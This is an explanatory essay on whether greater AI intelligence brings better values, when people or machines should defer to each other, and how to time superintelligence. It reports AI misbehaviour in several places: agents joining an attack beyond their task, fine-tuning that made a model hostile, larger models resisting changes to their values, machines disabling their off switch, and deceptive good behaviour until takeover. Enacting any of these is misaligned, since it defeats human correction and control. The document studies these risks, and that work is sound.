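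Häggström answers that a Go-playing program could certainly consider the thought that something matters more than Go, but might reject it, since greater intelligence also makes a mind less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "does more to win games", the thought is false. If it means something else, such as breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments, the program could agree that killing people would break them and still carry on, because it cares only about Go.

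The supposed logical slip does not remove the danger, because a system that can outwit people for control of bank accounts, power stations and armies is dangerous whether or not its skill counts as general intelligence. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very serious damage.

Their objection is stronger against the idea of a mind with one clear final goal. Häggström says that if a paperclip maker gave up paperclips after reflecting on deeper values, its real goal must have been something else all along. He later concedes that this argument is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. People's goals are vague and often conflict, which is partly why reflection changes them. A system trained on human writing may be similar, in which case reflection could change its aims considerably, for better or worse.

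### From seeing the good to doing it

Many people expect such changes to be for the better because they think understanding improves character. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. But these scientists and intellectuals all had human brains and upbringings, so the pattern is weak evidence about a mind that has neither.

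The philosopher Peter Railton develops this hope further. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, and points to the mental deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, developers could not easily remove a system's moral responsiveness without damaging its general ability.

The boldest version relies on moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks. Häggström points out that it also requires that any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover these truths, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. The last condition is a strong form of internalism. Dung reports a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If these shares were independent probabilities, the chance that both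 views were true would be 27%. The real overlap is probably smaller, because realists are more likely to reject internalism. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, which an AI system might not be.

Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not protect anyone. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give wise advice, but feel no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist would say that the professor doesn't genuinely judge anything to be wrong and only uses the words. By the same reasoning, an AI system that announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone would not have made a genuine moral judgement. This changes only how we describe the system and doesn't prevent the killing.

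Some agents showed a similar gap between recognition and action when they joined the Hugging Face attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Recognising the limits of a task is very different from discovering a moral truth, but the agents' understanding did not reliably guide their conduct.

Railton's suggestion is harder to dismiss because it concerns how minds learn, which no definition can settle. Dung replies that developers can train a system to excel on almost any measure, including a pointless one. For instance, some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether training on an arbitrary measure could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

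Even if a more intelligent system discovered moral truths and acted on them, people might not like the result. Häggström considers the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. A system compelled by this truth would have reason to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once proposed a compromise in which people and animals keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion or so galaxies. But people could secure that compromise only if they could still choose the system's values.

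### The superwisdom thesis

*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay on an online forum, argues that knowledge and motive are not separate. It claims that telling better from worse is part of intelligence, so a system able to improve itself could not keep a destructive goal. In support, it cites newborns who recognise their mother's voice, the efficiency of honeycomb, and features that natural selection has preserved across species. It concludes that a superintelligence would value people as part of a complex world, and that the greatest danger comes from trying to control it.

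The essay's examples don't show that a more intelligent system would have better aims. Hexagonal cells do enclose a given area with less wall than square ones (about 7% less, not the 15% the essay gives), but that makes them better only for someone who wants to save wall. The same geometry is as useful for storing explosives as for storing honey. Natural selection has preserved parasites as well as parental care. If complexity made things valuable, a superintelligence might want to replace people with something more complex.

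The essay's advice is also risky. If developers removed the constraints on a system and the thesis turned out to be false, they would have given up their means of correcting the mistake.

### Would reflective minds agree?

Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures a system's changing goal as a path through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, such paths can end almost anywhere. If moral truth compels every intelligent mind, they all end in the same place. There could also be a few end points, some good for people and some terrible. Developers would then have to give the system an initial goal from which reflection would lead to a good end point. They would not need to specify the final goal exactly, but they could not rely on the system to choose well just because it was intelligent.

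MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers a similar question about whole societies, including ones run by AI systems. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but a surviving civilisation achieves only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2% of that value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. The numbers are illustrative, though close to his own views. If they are roughly right, poor aims could lose most of the future's potential value even without a takeover.

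One way to avoid this would be for most people with power to reach an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to pursue it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues against expecting this even under reasonably good conditions. It rejects present moral agreement and past moral progress as grounds for optimism. Present agreement is weak evidence because nearly everyone wants food, safety and health whatever else they value, so people who agree about these might disagree sharply once technology had supplied them. In a reply to a reader, one of the Forethought authors added that even if moral realism is true, many or most people might not act on the right views.

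Someone who rejects moral realism can ask much the same question. MacAskill suggests replacing "the correct moral view" with the preferences a person would have after ideal reflection.

### Asking what people would want

People can't carry out an ideal process of reflection, but a superior intelligence might be able to work out where it would lead. Yudkowsky proposed this in a 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B gives him what he would have asked for if he had known. For humanity as a whole, the system would:

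1. model what each person wants, including how they would like to change;
2. work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together;
3. look for agreement among these wishes, giving more weight to strong, clear ones than to weak or muddled ones;
4. act where the wishes agree, and otherwise hold back.

This is not majority rule. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

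In his 2014 book, Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for the general strategy of specifying a way to find out what is good and leaving the system to carry it out. He considered telling a system to do whatever is morally right, which could lead it to do something like convert everything into pleasure. He also considered having it choose the morally permissible action that people's extrapolated wishes favour. Either approach leaves room for moral progress, whereas a society that had built its prevailing moral opinions into a machine in 1700 might have built in support for slavery.

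The procedure needs a list of whose wishes count before it can start, so it cannot choose the list itself. Yudkowsky included all living humans, partly so that nobody would need to fight for a place. Animals, future people and any conscious machines would then count only as far as living humans, on reflection, cared about them, so a longer list could give a different answer.

People might also fail to agree, however long they thought. Suppose that after perfect reflection humanity divided into three equal groups with these rankings:

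| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wilderness | Cities | Space settlement |
| B | Cities | Space settlement | Wilderness |
| C | Space settlement | Wilderness | Cities |

If two thirds of people prefer wilderness to cities, two thirds prefer cities to space settlement, and two thirds prefer space settlement to wilderness, then no option is what humanity wants overall. One person could also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they considered first. Yudkowsky's system would do little in such cases, which is safer than picking a winner but might leave few cases where it could act.

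Checking the answer is the hardest part. The procedure is most useful when its answer differs from what people already think, which is also when they are least able to judge it. If the system reported that people would, on reflection, stop having children, this could be an insight or an error. Yudkowsky discussed a "last judge", a person who would see the predicted outcome and could only accept or veto it. Such a judge might catch an obvious horror but miss a subtle one, and might veto a real improvement because it looked strange. Developers could also give the system only writings from before 1800 and test whether it predicted later changes in moral opinion. But that would test how well it predicts what people came to believe, which may differ from what they would believe after ideal reflection.

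Developers would also have to turn a phrase like "if they knew more" into a measurable target, which would be another proxy goal. Even if the system found the correct answer, it might lack the legitimate authority to act on it.

Extrapolated volition is a good goal for a system, but defining it doesn't make a system pursue it. A system that understood people's deepest wishes but whose only goal was to make paperclips could use that understanding to manipulate people. Yudkowsky later described extrapolated volition as a target for developers who could already align a superintelligence with a very complicated goal.

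### What current models show

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems become more moral as they become more capable. *Utility Engineering* (2025), one of the best-known studies of models' values, gives this assumption little support. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tested how well a single scale of value explained the choices. More capable models were more consistent, in that they less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But their values were not always better. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also tended to be more opposed to changes in their values.

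These were answers to short questions with nothing at stake, and may not predict what a model would do. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied the cultural values that models express and found that the results could depend heavily on how researchers presented the questions. Models also differ in their training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of intelligence.

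Changing the aims of a single model gives a cleaner test. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions on unrelated subjects about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. So a little training can make a model's expressed aims much worse while leaving it able to write code and converse, which supports the weak form of the thesis. But the bad behaviour spread well beyond code, which suggests that the model had linked different kinds of bad conduct. If good conduct spreads in the same way, training could push a model towards good aims more than the strong form allows.

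The evidence from 2026 is mostly about how models behave. In OpenAI's experiment after the Hugging Face attack, running the same models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could make them far less likely to break into surrounding systems. The models were no less intelligent, so their behavior depended heavily on the conditions people chose. The experiment doesn't show whether the models' aims changed or only their behavior.

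## Do people decide better when they defer to a more capable system?

People defer to a system when they follow its advice instead of their own judgement, and a system defers to people when it lets them stop or overrule it. Psychologists began studying whether people decide better when they defer long before AI could give useful advice.

### Rules against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making predictions from the same facts about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as thinking the facts over informally, sometimes with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to turn the facts into a prediction. A parole board,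 for instance, could discuss a prisoner's case or add up points for age and earlier offences. Meehl found about twenty comparisons of the two methods, and in nearly all of them the mechanical method predicted at least as well.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with mechanical prediction on questions of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage over more experienced experts, and the advantage was larger when the experts had interviewed the person.

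Meehl also described when people should overrule a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows he has just broken his leg, the friend should ignore the formula because it doesn't account for broken legs. People are good at noticing such facts but worse at weighing many facts together, so they tend to see exceptions where there are none.

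### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail hearings show how often people are right to overrule an algorithm. In one large city in the eastern United States, judges see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. The algorithm recommends release or detention, and judges often overrule it.

Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gets around this by using the court's nearly random assignment of cases. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the people lenient judges release give an idea of how the people detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges would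 not look worse merely for releasing more people.

When the judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have. Nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They used the facts it had much as their colleagues did, but made better use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone was arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail.

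A court could therefore do better than the algorithm by letting only its best judges overrule it. The court would have to identify those judges by their track records, because they are similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, though they are less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

People may also follow an algorithm more than they realise. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. A person who has seen the algorithm's answer is therefore not a fully independent check on it. Judges may follow recommendations partly because doing so makes their decisions easier to defend if a defendant commits another crime.

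### Combining people and AI

Many organisations give people AI advice but leave the final decision to them, hoping to combine the strengths of both. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each effect in standard deviations to compare different kinds of task.

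| Performance of the human–AI combination | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| Same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Same, for creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |

AI advice helped people, but on average the stronger of the two, people or AI, would have done better still working alone. In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI advice 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, where people did better than the AI, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer,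 made no significant difference.

If this pattern holds, human involvement will lower performance in more and more tasks as AI improves. But in over 95% of the combinations, people made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, which may be a poor way to divide the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their results were positive on average, but too few to rule out chance. The experiments also used measures such as average accuracy, which may barely reflect a rare but disastrous error that a person would have caught.

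### Doctors and patients

In medicine, combining human judgment with AI has had both good and bad results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result from 2023, in which AI predictions did not help radiologists on average unless the radiologists also received background information about the patient.

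The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI sorted the X-rays by risk, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 when two radiologists read every X-ray, and cut the number of readings by 44%. Results published in early 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. Radiologists still made the final decision, but they deferred to the AI on where to focus.

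Patients may gain less than doctors because they don't know what to ask. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 1,300 people in Britain, who had to work out what was wrong in short medical scenarios. Given the full scenario, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than those who used a search engine or other familiar sources. The people using the models often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion. These models and GPT-4 are now old, so today's models might ask better questions.

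The evidence on whether doctors are right to depart from guidelines is mixed. Research that Angelova and colleagues cite found that most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

### Forecasting contests

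Forecasting is closer to the judgements that governments make. The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, are a demanding standard. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

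The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. Based on the rate of progress at the time, the institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026.

AI systems may already forecast as well as superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the results of several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from those of superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern unusual events and require more judgement than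 data.

The claim has two main weaknesses. First, the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, complains in *Not So Fast* that AI has caught up with their past performance, not with people forecasting now. Second, entrants can see the market's price, which is the crowd's own estimate, for many questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that none of 527 entrants reliably beat the price it was given. The same is true of the superforecasters, so parity on these questions may partly mean that both sides stayed close to the same crowd estimate.

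Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI would not pass its selected professional forecasters until mid-2027, and the professionals still won its spring contest. But on 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). These results are compatible because the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. One man in Texas built the winning system, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

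The AI systems' clearest advantage is the amount of research they can do. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company writes that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Even so, he considers the tournaments more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. Speed and price will matter to users even if AI systems are only as accurate as human forecasters. According to Hindustan Times, a superforecast costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI firm charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

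### A machine that lets people decide

A machine can also defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and let them decide.

Suppose the machine thinks its plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

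0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the person always knows whether the plan is good, they will allow it when it is and stop it when it isn't, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, they block some good plans and allow some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring beats acting only if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4, the machine's own chance of doing harm by acting. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the machine estimates that its plan is more likely good than bad, it should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would.

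| Machine's confidence in its plan | Value of acting | Value of a perfect human check | Deferring wins if people err less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains if it is unsure whether its plan is good or bad, because it learns which from the person's decision. But a machine that is certain of its goal has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human error.

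The table suggests that a machine's uncertainty alone won't reliably keep it under human control as it becomes more capable. A more capable machine will often have better grounds for confidence, and people will make more mistakes in judging plans they don't understand. Both changes weaken its reason to defer. Developers could make the machine less confident than the evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful, especially if it had many options to choose from. The machine might also have another way to learn what people want, in which case it could disable the switch, learn their wishes that way and decide for itself.

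High stakes can restore a machine's reason to defer to people. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −1,000. Acting on it has an expected value of −0.1, slightly worse than the 0 from switching off. Deferring to a person who errs 30% of the time has an expected value of about 3.9, and deferring is better than switching off as long as the person errs less than about half the time. So a machine that gave proper weight to rare disasters could have good reason to consult people much less accurate than itself.

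### What obedience costs and protects

A robot that always obeys can't do better than the orders it receives. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares it with a robot that treats orders as evidence of what a person wants, then does what seems best. If the person sometimes errs and the second robot's model of the person is right, that robot does better on average. In the long run, its advantage is largest with people who make many mistakes, though it learns more slowly from them because their orders are less informative.

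The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something people care about. For example, a travel assistant that considers only price and duration would treat its owner's request for a slow, expensive train as a mistake and book a flight. If the owner wanted to avoid flying for the sake of the climate, an assistant that just followed orders would have been better. In simulations, robots with such gaps in their models disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant factors were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

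The off-switch example shows how a wrong model can lead a machine to make a worse decision. Suppose the machine is 99% confident when it should be only 60% confident, and the person errs 10% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5. An obedient machine would have deferred and avoided that loss, even without knowing it was overconfident.

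Milli and colleagues also suggest how a robot could detect gaps in its model. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. It should nearly always find that it would have, because a robot that has received only one order knows little about what the person wants. If its model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. This worked well in simulations, but the simulated people made simple, random errors. Real people's errors can be systematic, like those of the weaker judges, and a robot could mistake them for preferences.

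The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of human wishes are reliable. That is sensible advice for a single robot with a single owner, but it doesn't cover whose orders count when people disagree, or how anyone would establish that the models were reliable enough.

### From bail hearings to the distant future

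Bail hearings, breast screening and forecasting contests produce many cases whose outcomes are known fairly quickly, so people can check whether deferring helps. A country deciding whether to let an AI system manage its economy for fifty years would have no such record. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them properly over years.

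Accuracy on short-term questions may be weak evidence of good long-term judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 0.4%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored forecasts on 38 near-term questions and found the two groups equally accurate overall, so their records gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

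People choosing a policy also need to forecast what would happen under each option, but they will see the result of only one. According to Astral Codex Ten's essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems from about a year before the essay did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts think today's systems are still worse at them than top superforecasters. Even an accurate answer could mislead. For example, countries that sign peace treaties may fight less because friendly countries are more likely to sign, in which case persuading hostile ones to sign would achieve little. Angelova and colleagues could deal with a similar problem because the court assigned many similar cases almost at random, but nobody can do that with humanity's future.

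The bail research also depends on a clear objective. Under the law, judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, so an algorithm that predicts misconduct better can improve their decisions. But no law settles how much present people should give up for future ones, or how to weigh freedom against safety. An AI system might predict the consequences of each choice perfectly and still have no special authority on which consequences are preferable. If its goal left something out, greater skill could make its choice worse.

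The algorithms in the bail and clinical research also had no reason to mislead anyone. If a superintelligence behaved well only until it could overpower people, as MIRI expects, its excellent record as an adviser would be good evidence of its ability but not of its honesty.

People can use better forecasts without handing over the choice if AI systems predict the effects of each option and people decide which effects they want. This resembles the division of labour that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. It is easiest when people can understand the options and compare the predictions with later events, as a finance ministry can with forecasts of next year's tax revenue. If a plan would take a century and no person fully understood it, people would still formally make the choice, but they would have to take nearly everything that informed it on trust.

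## Could superior AI make the world safer than people could alone?

A superintelligence that people had to take on trust would be dangerous, but people also face serious dangers without one. A vaccine or a treaty usually deals with only one of these dangers, but Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence with good aims could reduce many at once. It could predict the effects of global decisions, help rival countries avoid war, counter new biological weapons and speed up medicine.

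In his 2014 book, he also argues that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters. Suppose people will eventually build both superintelligence and tiny machines that copy themselves. If the machines come first, people have to survive them without help and then survive the arrival of superintelligence too. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help people deal with the machines. This favours building superintelligence early, although surviving the machines alone might also make people better at cooperating.

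### Risks that accumulate and risks people face once

A large asteroid is about as likely to hit the Earth in one year as in the next, so a civilisation that waits twice as long faces roughly twice the risk. In his book, Bostrom calls a risk that accumulates this way a state risk. A step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a transition risk, comes with a single change, such as an operation that might kill the patient. Building superintelligence would carry a step risk, but if it went well it might end many state risks.

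Suppose that dangers unrelated to AI have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and that building superintelligence now has a 20% chance of doing so. Both figures are invented. Building it now gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. Waiting 50 years costs about 4.9% of the chance of survival, because 0.999 to the 50th power is 0.951. If the transition risk has by then become x, the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is

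0.951 × (1 − x)

This is above 80% only if x is below about 15.9%. Fifty years of safety research would therefore have to remove about a fifth of the original danger, which seems a modest target. The answer changes quickly with the size of the other risks:

| Other risks, per year | Chance of survival lost in 50 years | Waiting pays if the transition risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 19.6% |
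| 0.1% | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.3% | 13.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 39.5% | Waiting never pays |

The main assumption is that a successful superintelligence ends the other risks completely. If it only halved the 0.1% risk, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the transition risk fell below 18%. If it left that risk unchanged, any reduction in the transition risk would justify the wait. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that nobody builds superintelligence in the meantime. Bostrom expects the yearly risk to grow as people develop other powerful technologies, including weaker AI systems that could help someone make a biological weapon.

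Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers when to stop waiting and deploy AGI. The best time is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe transition by the same proportion as other dangers would lower the chance of reaching it. With the figures above, waiting is worthwhile at first if each year adds more than about 0.08 percentage points to the 80% chance of success. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

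### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only the welfare of people who already exist. For them, ordinary death is the largest background risk, and about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the choice is between building superintelligence immediately and never building it, and failure kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

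(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any risk x below about 97%, but this threshold depends heavily on how much medical advances would extend people's lives. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

People can also wait for safety research. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if they build now, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after success. Bostrom finds that average life expectancy is highest after a wait of

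t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or with no wait if this is negative. With his death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, the formula gives these waits:

| Risk of catastrophe now | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

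Waiting is often pointless when research is slow, and it doesn't need to last long when research is fast. Waits are longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate or slower.

The choice of whom to count matters more than the details of the formula. A death rate of 1 in 40 is 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% risk to humanity in the earlier example. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months, while Binder's rule gives about 29 years if people care only about humanity's survival and the yearly risk to humanity is 0.1%. Binder concluded from this difference that selfish developers should accept larger risks than humanity should, so sharing safety techniques with them could encourage them to go ahead too soon.

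Bostrom finds that the best wait is usually longer if people care less about the distant future, and shorter if they expect a much better life after success. Giving priority to the worst off also shortens it, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A separate breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay, and Bostrom notes that AI systems short of superintelligence might produce one.

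He also expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours developing the system quickly, then pausing before full use, usually for months or a few years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Most of the benefit comes from this assumed speed-up, and nobody has measured how large it would be.

### The critics

The paper surprised readers who knew Bostrom for his work on future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the paper leaves out those generations and most of what living people want. Many living people care about their descendants and about humanity as a whole. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in return for living to age 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Zvi Mowshowitz called the paper "highly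 disappointing" in *AI #156 Part 2*.

Bostrom allows for people valuing extra years less as their lives get longer, but he assumes this effect is mild. With that assumption and no discount for later years, a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan. Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom himself doubts that people would accept a 50% chance.

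The critics also worry about how people will use the result. Häggström thinks Bostrom can deny recommending haste by saying he only followed one moral view to its conclusion, while readers remember the surgery comparison. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse that view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. In the preface to the paper's forum version, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had planned a second analysis aimed at reducing the risk to humanity's survival, but set it aside and said it might never get done.

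His paper shows that delay harms people, and those who call for a long halt should take that harm into account. But it gives little support to any particular date, because counting future people can change the recommended delay from months to decades.

### Using AI to make AI safer

If AI systems can do safety research, people may be able to reduce the transition risk faster than they could alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this *AI for AI safety* in a 2025 essay. AI systems could help make their successors safe, estimate how risky a new system is, and help people hold back when the risk is too high. For example, AI systems could repair software, watch for escaped AI systems, or design ways for countries to check that others are keeping an agreement.

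Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up capability research, which produces still better AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely speeds up the work of making the next system safe. If AI triples the pace of capability research but safety research still moves at human speed, safety researchers have only a third as long to prepare for each advance. Carlsmith therefore wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

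Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but cannot yet overpower humanity. Slowing down during this period would improve safety more than slowing down earlier, when AI could help less. But it would keep people close to the danger, and he admits that a plan to race toward dangerous AI and then slow down invites doubt about whether anyone will slow down. It is also unclear whether such a period would occur or how long it would last.

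MIRI's leaders think AI systems will remain too unsafe or too unhelpful for safety work until researchers make radical progress, and that people may first need to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith replies that giving up on AI help now would mean losing the most powerful tool available. He lists several ways that using AI for this work could fail, including AI systems deliberately doing it badly and a shortage of time or political will.

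### What automated researchers can already do

An experiment from August 2026 gives some support to Carlsmith's hope. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on alignment, the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people want. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten known faults in smaller models, including lying under pressure, seeking power, exploiting flawed tests and agreeing with whatever the user believes.

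For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate system scored the results on three to five tests and combined the scores using a geometric mean, so a method that made no gain on one test scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

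The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and methods the researchers selected worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. An AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour in multi-turn conversations found improvement in almost every case.

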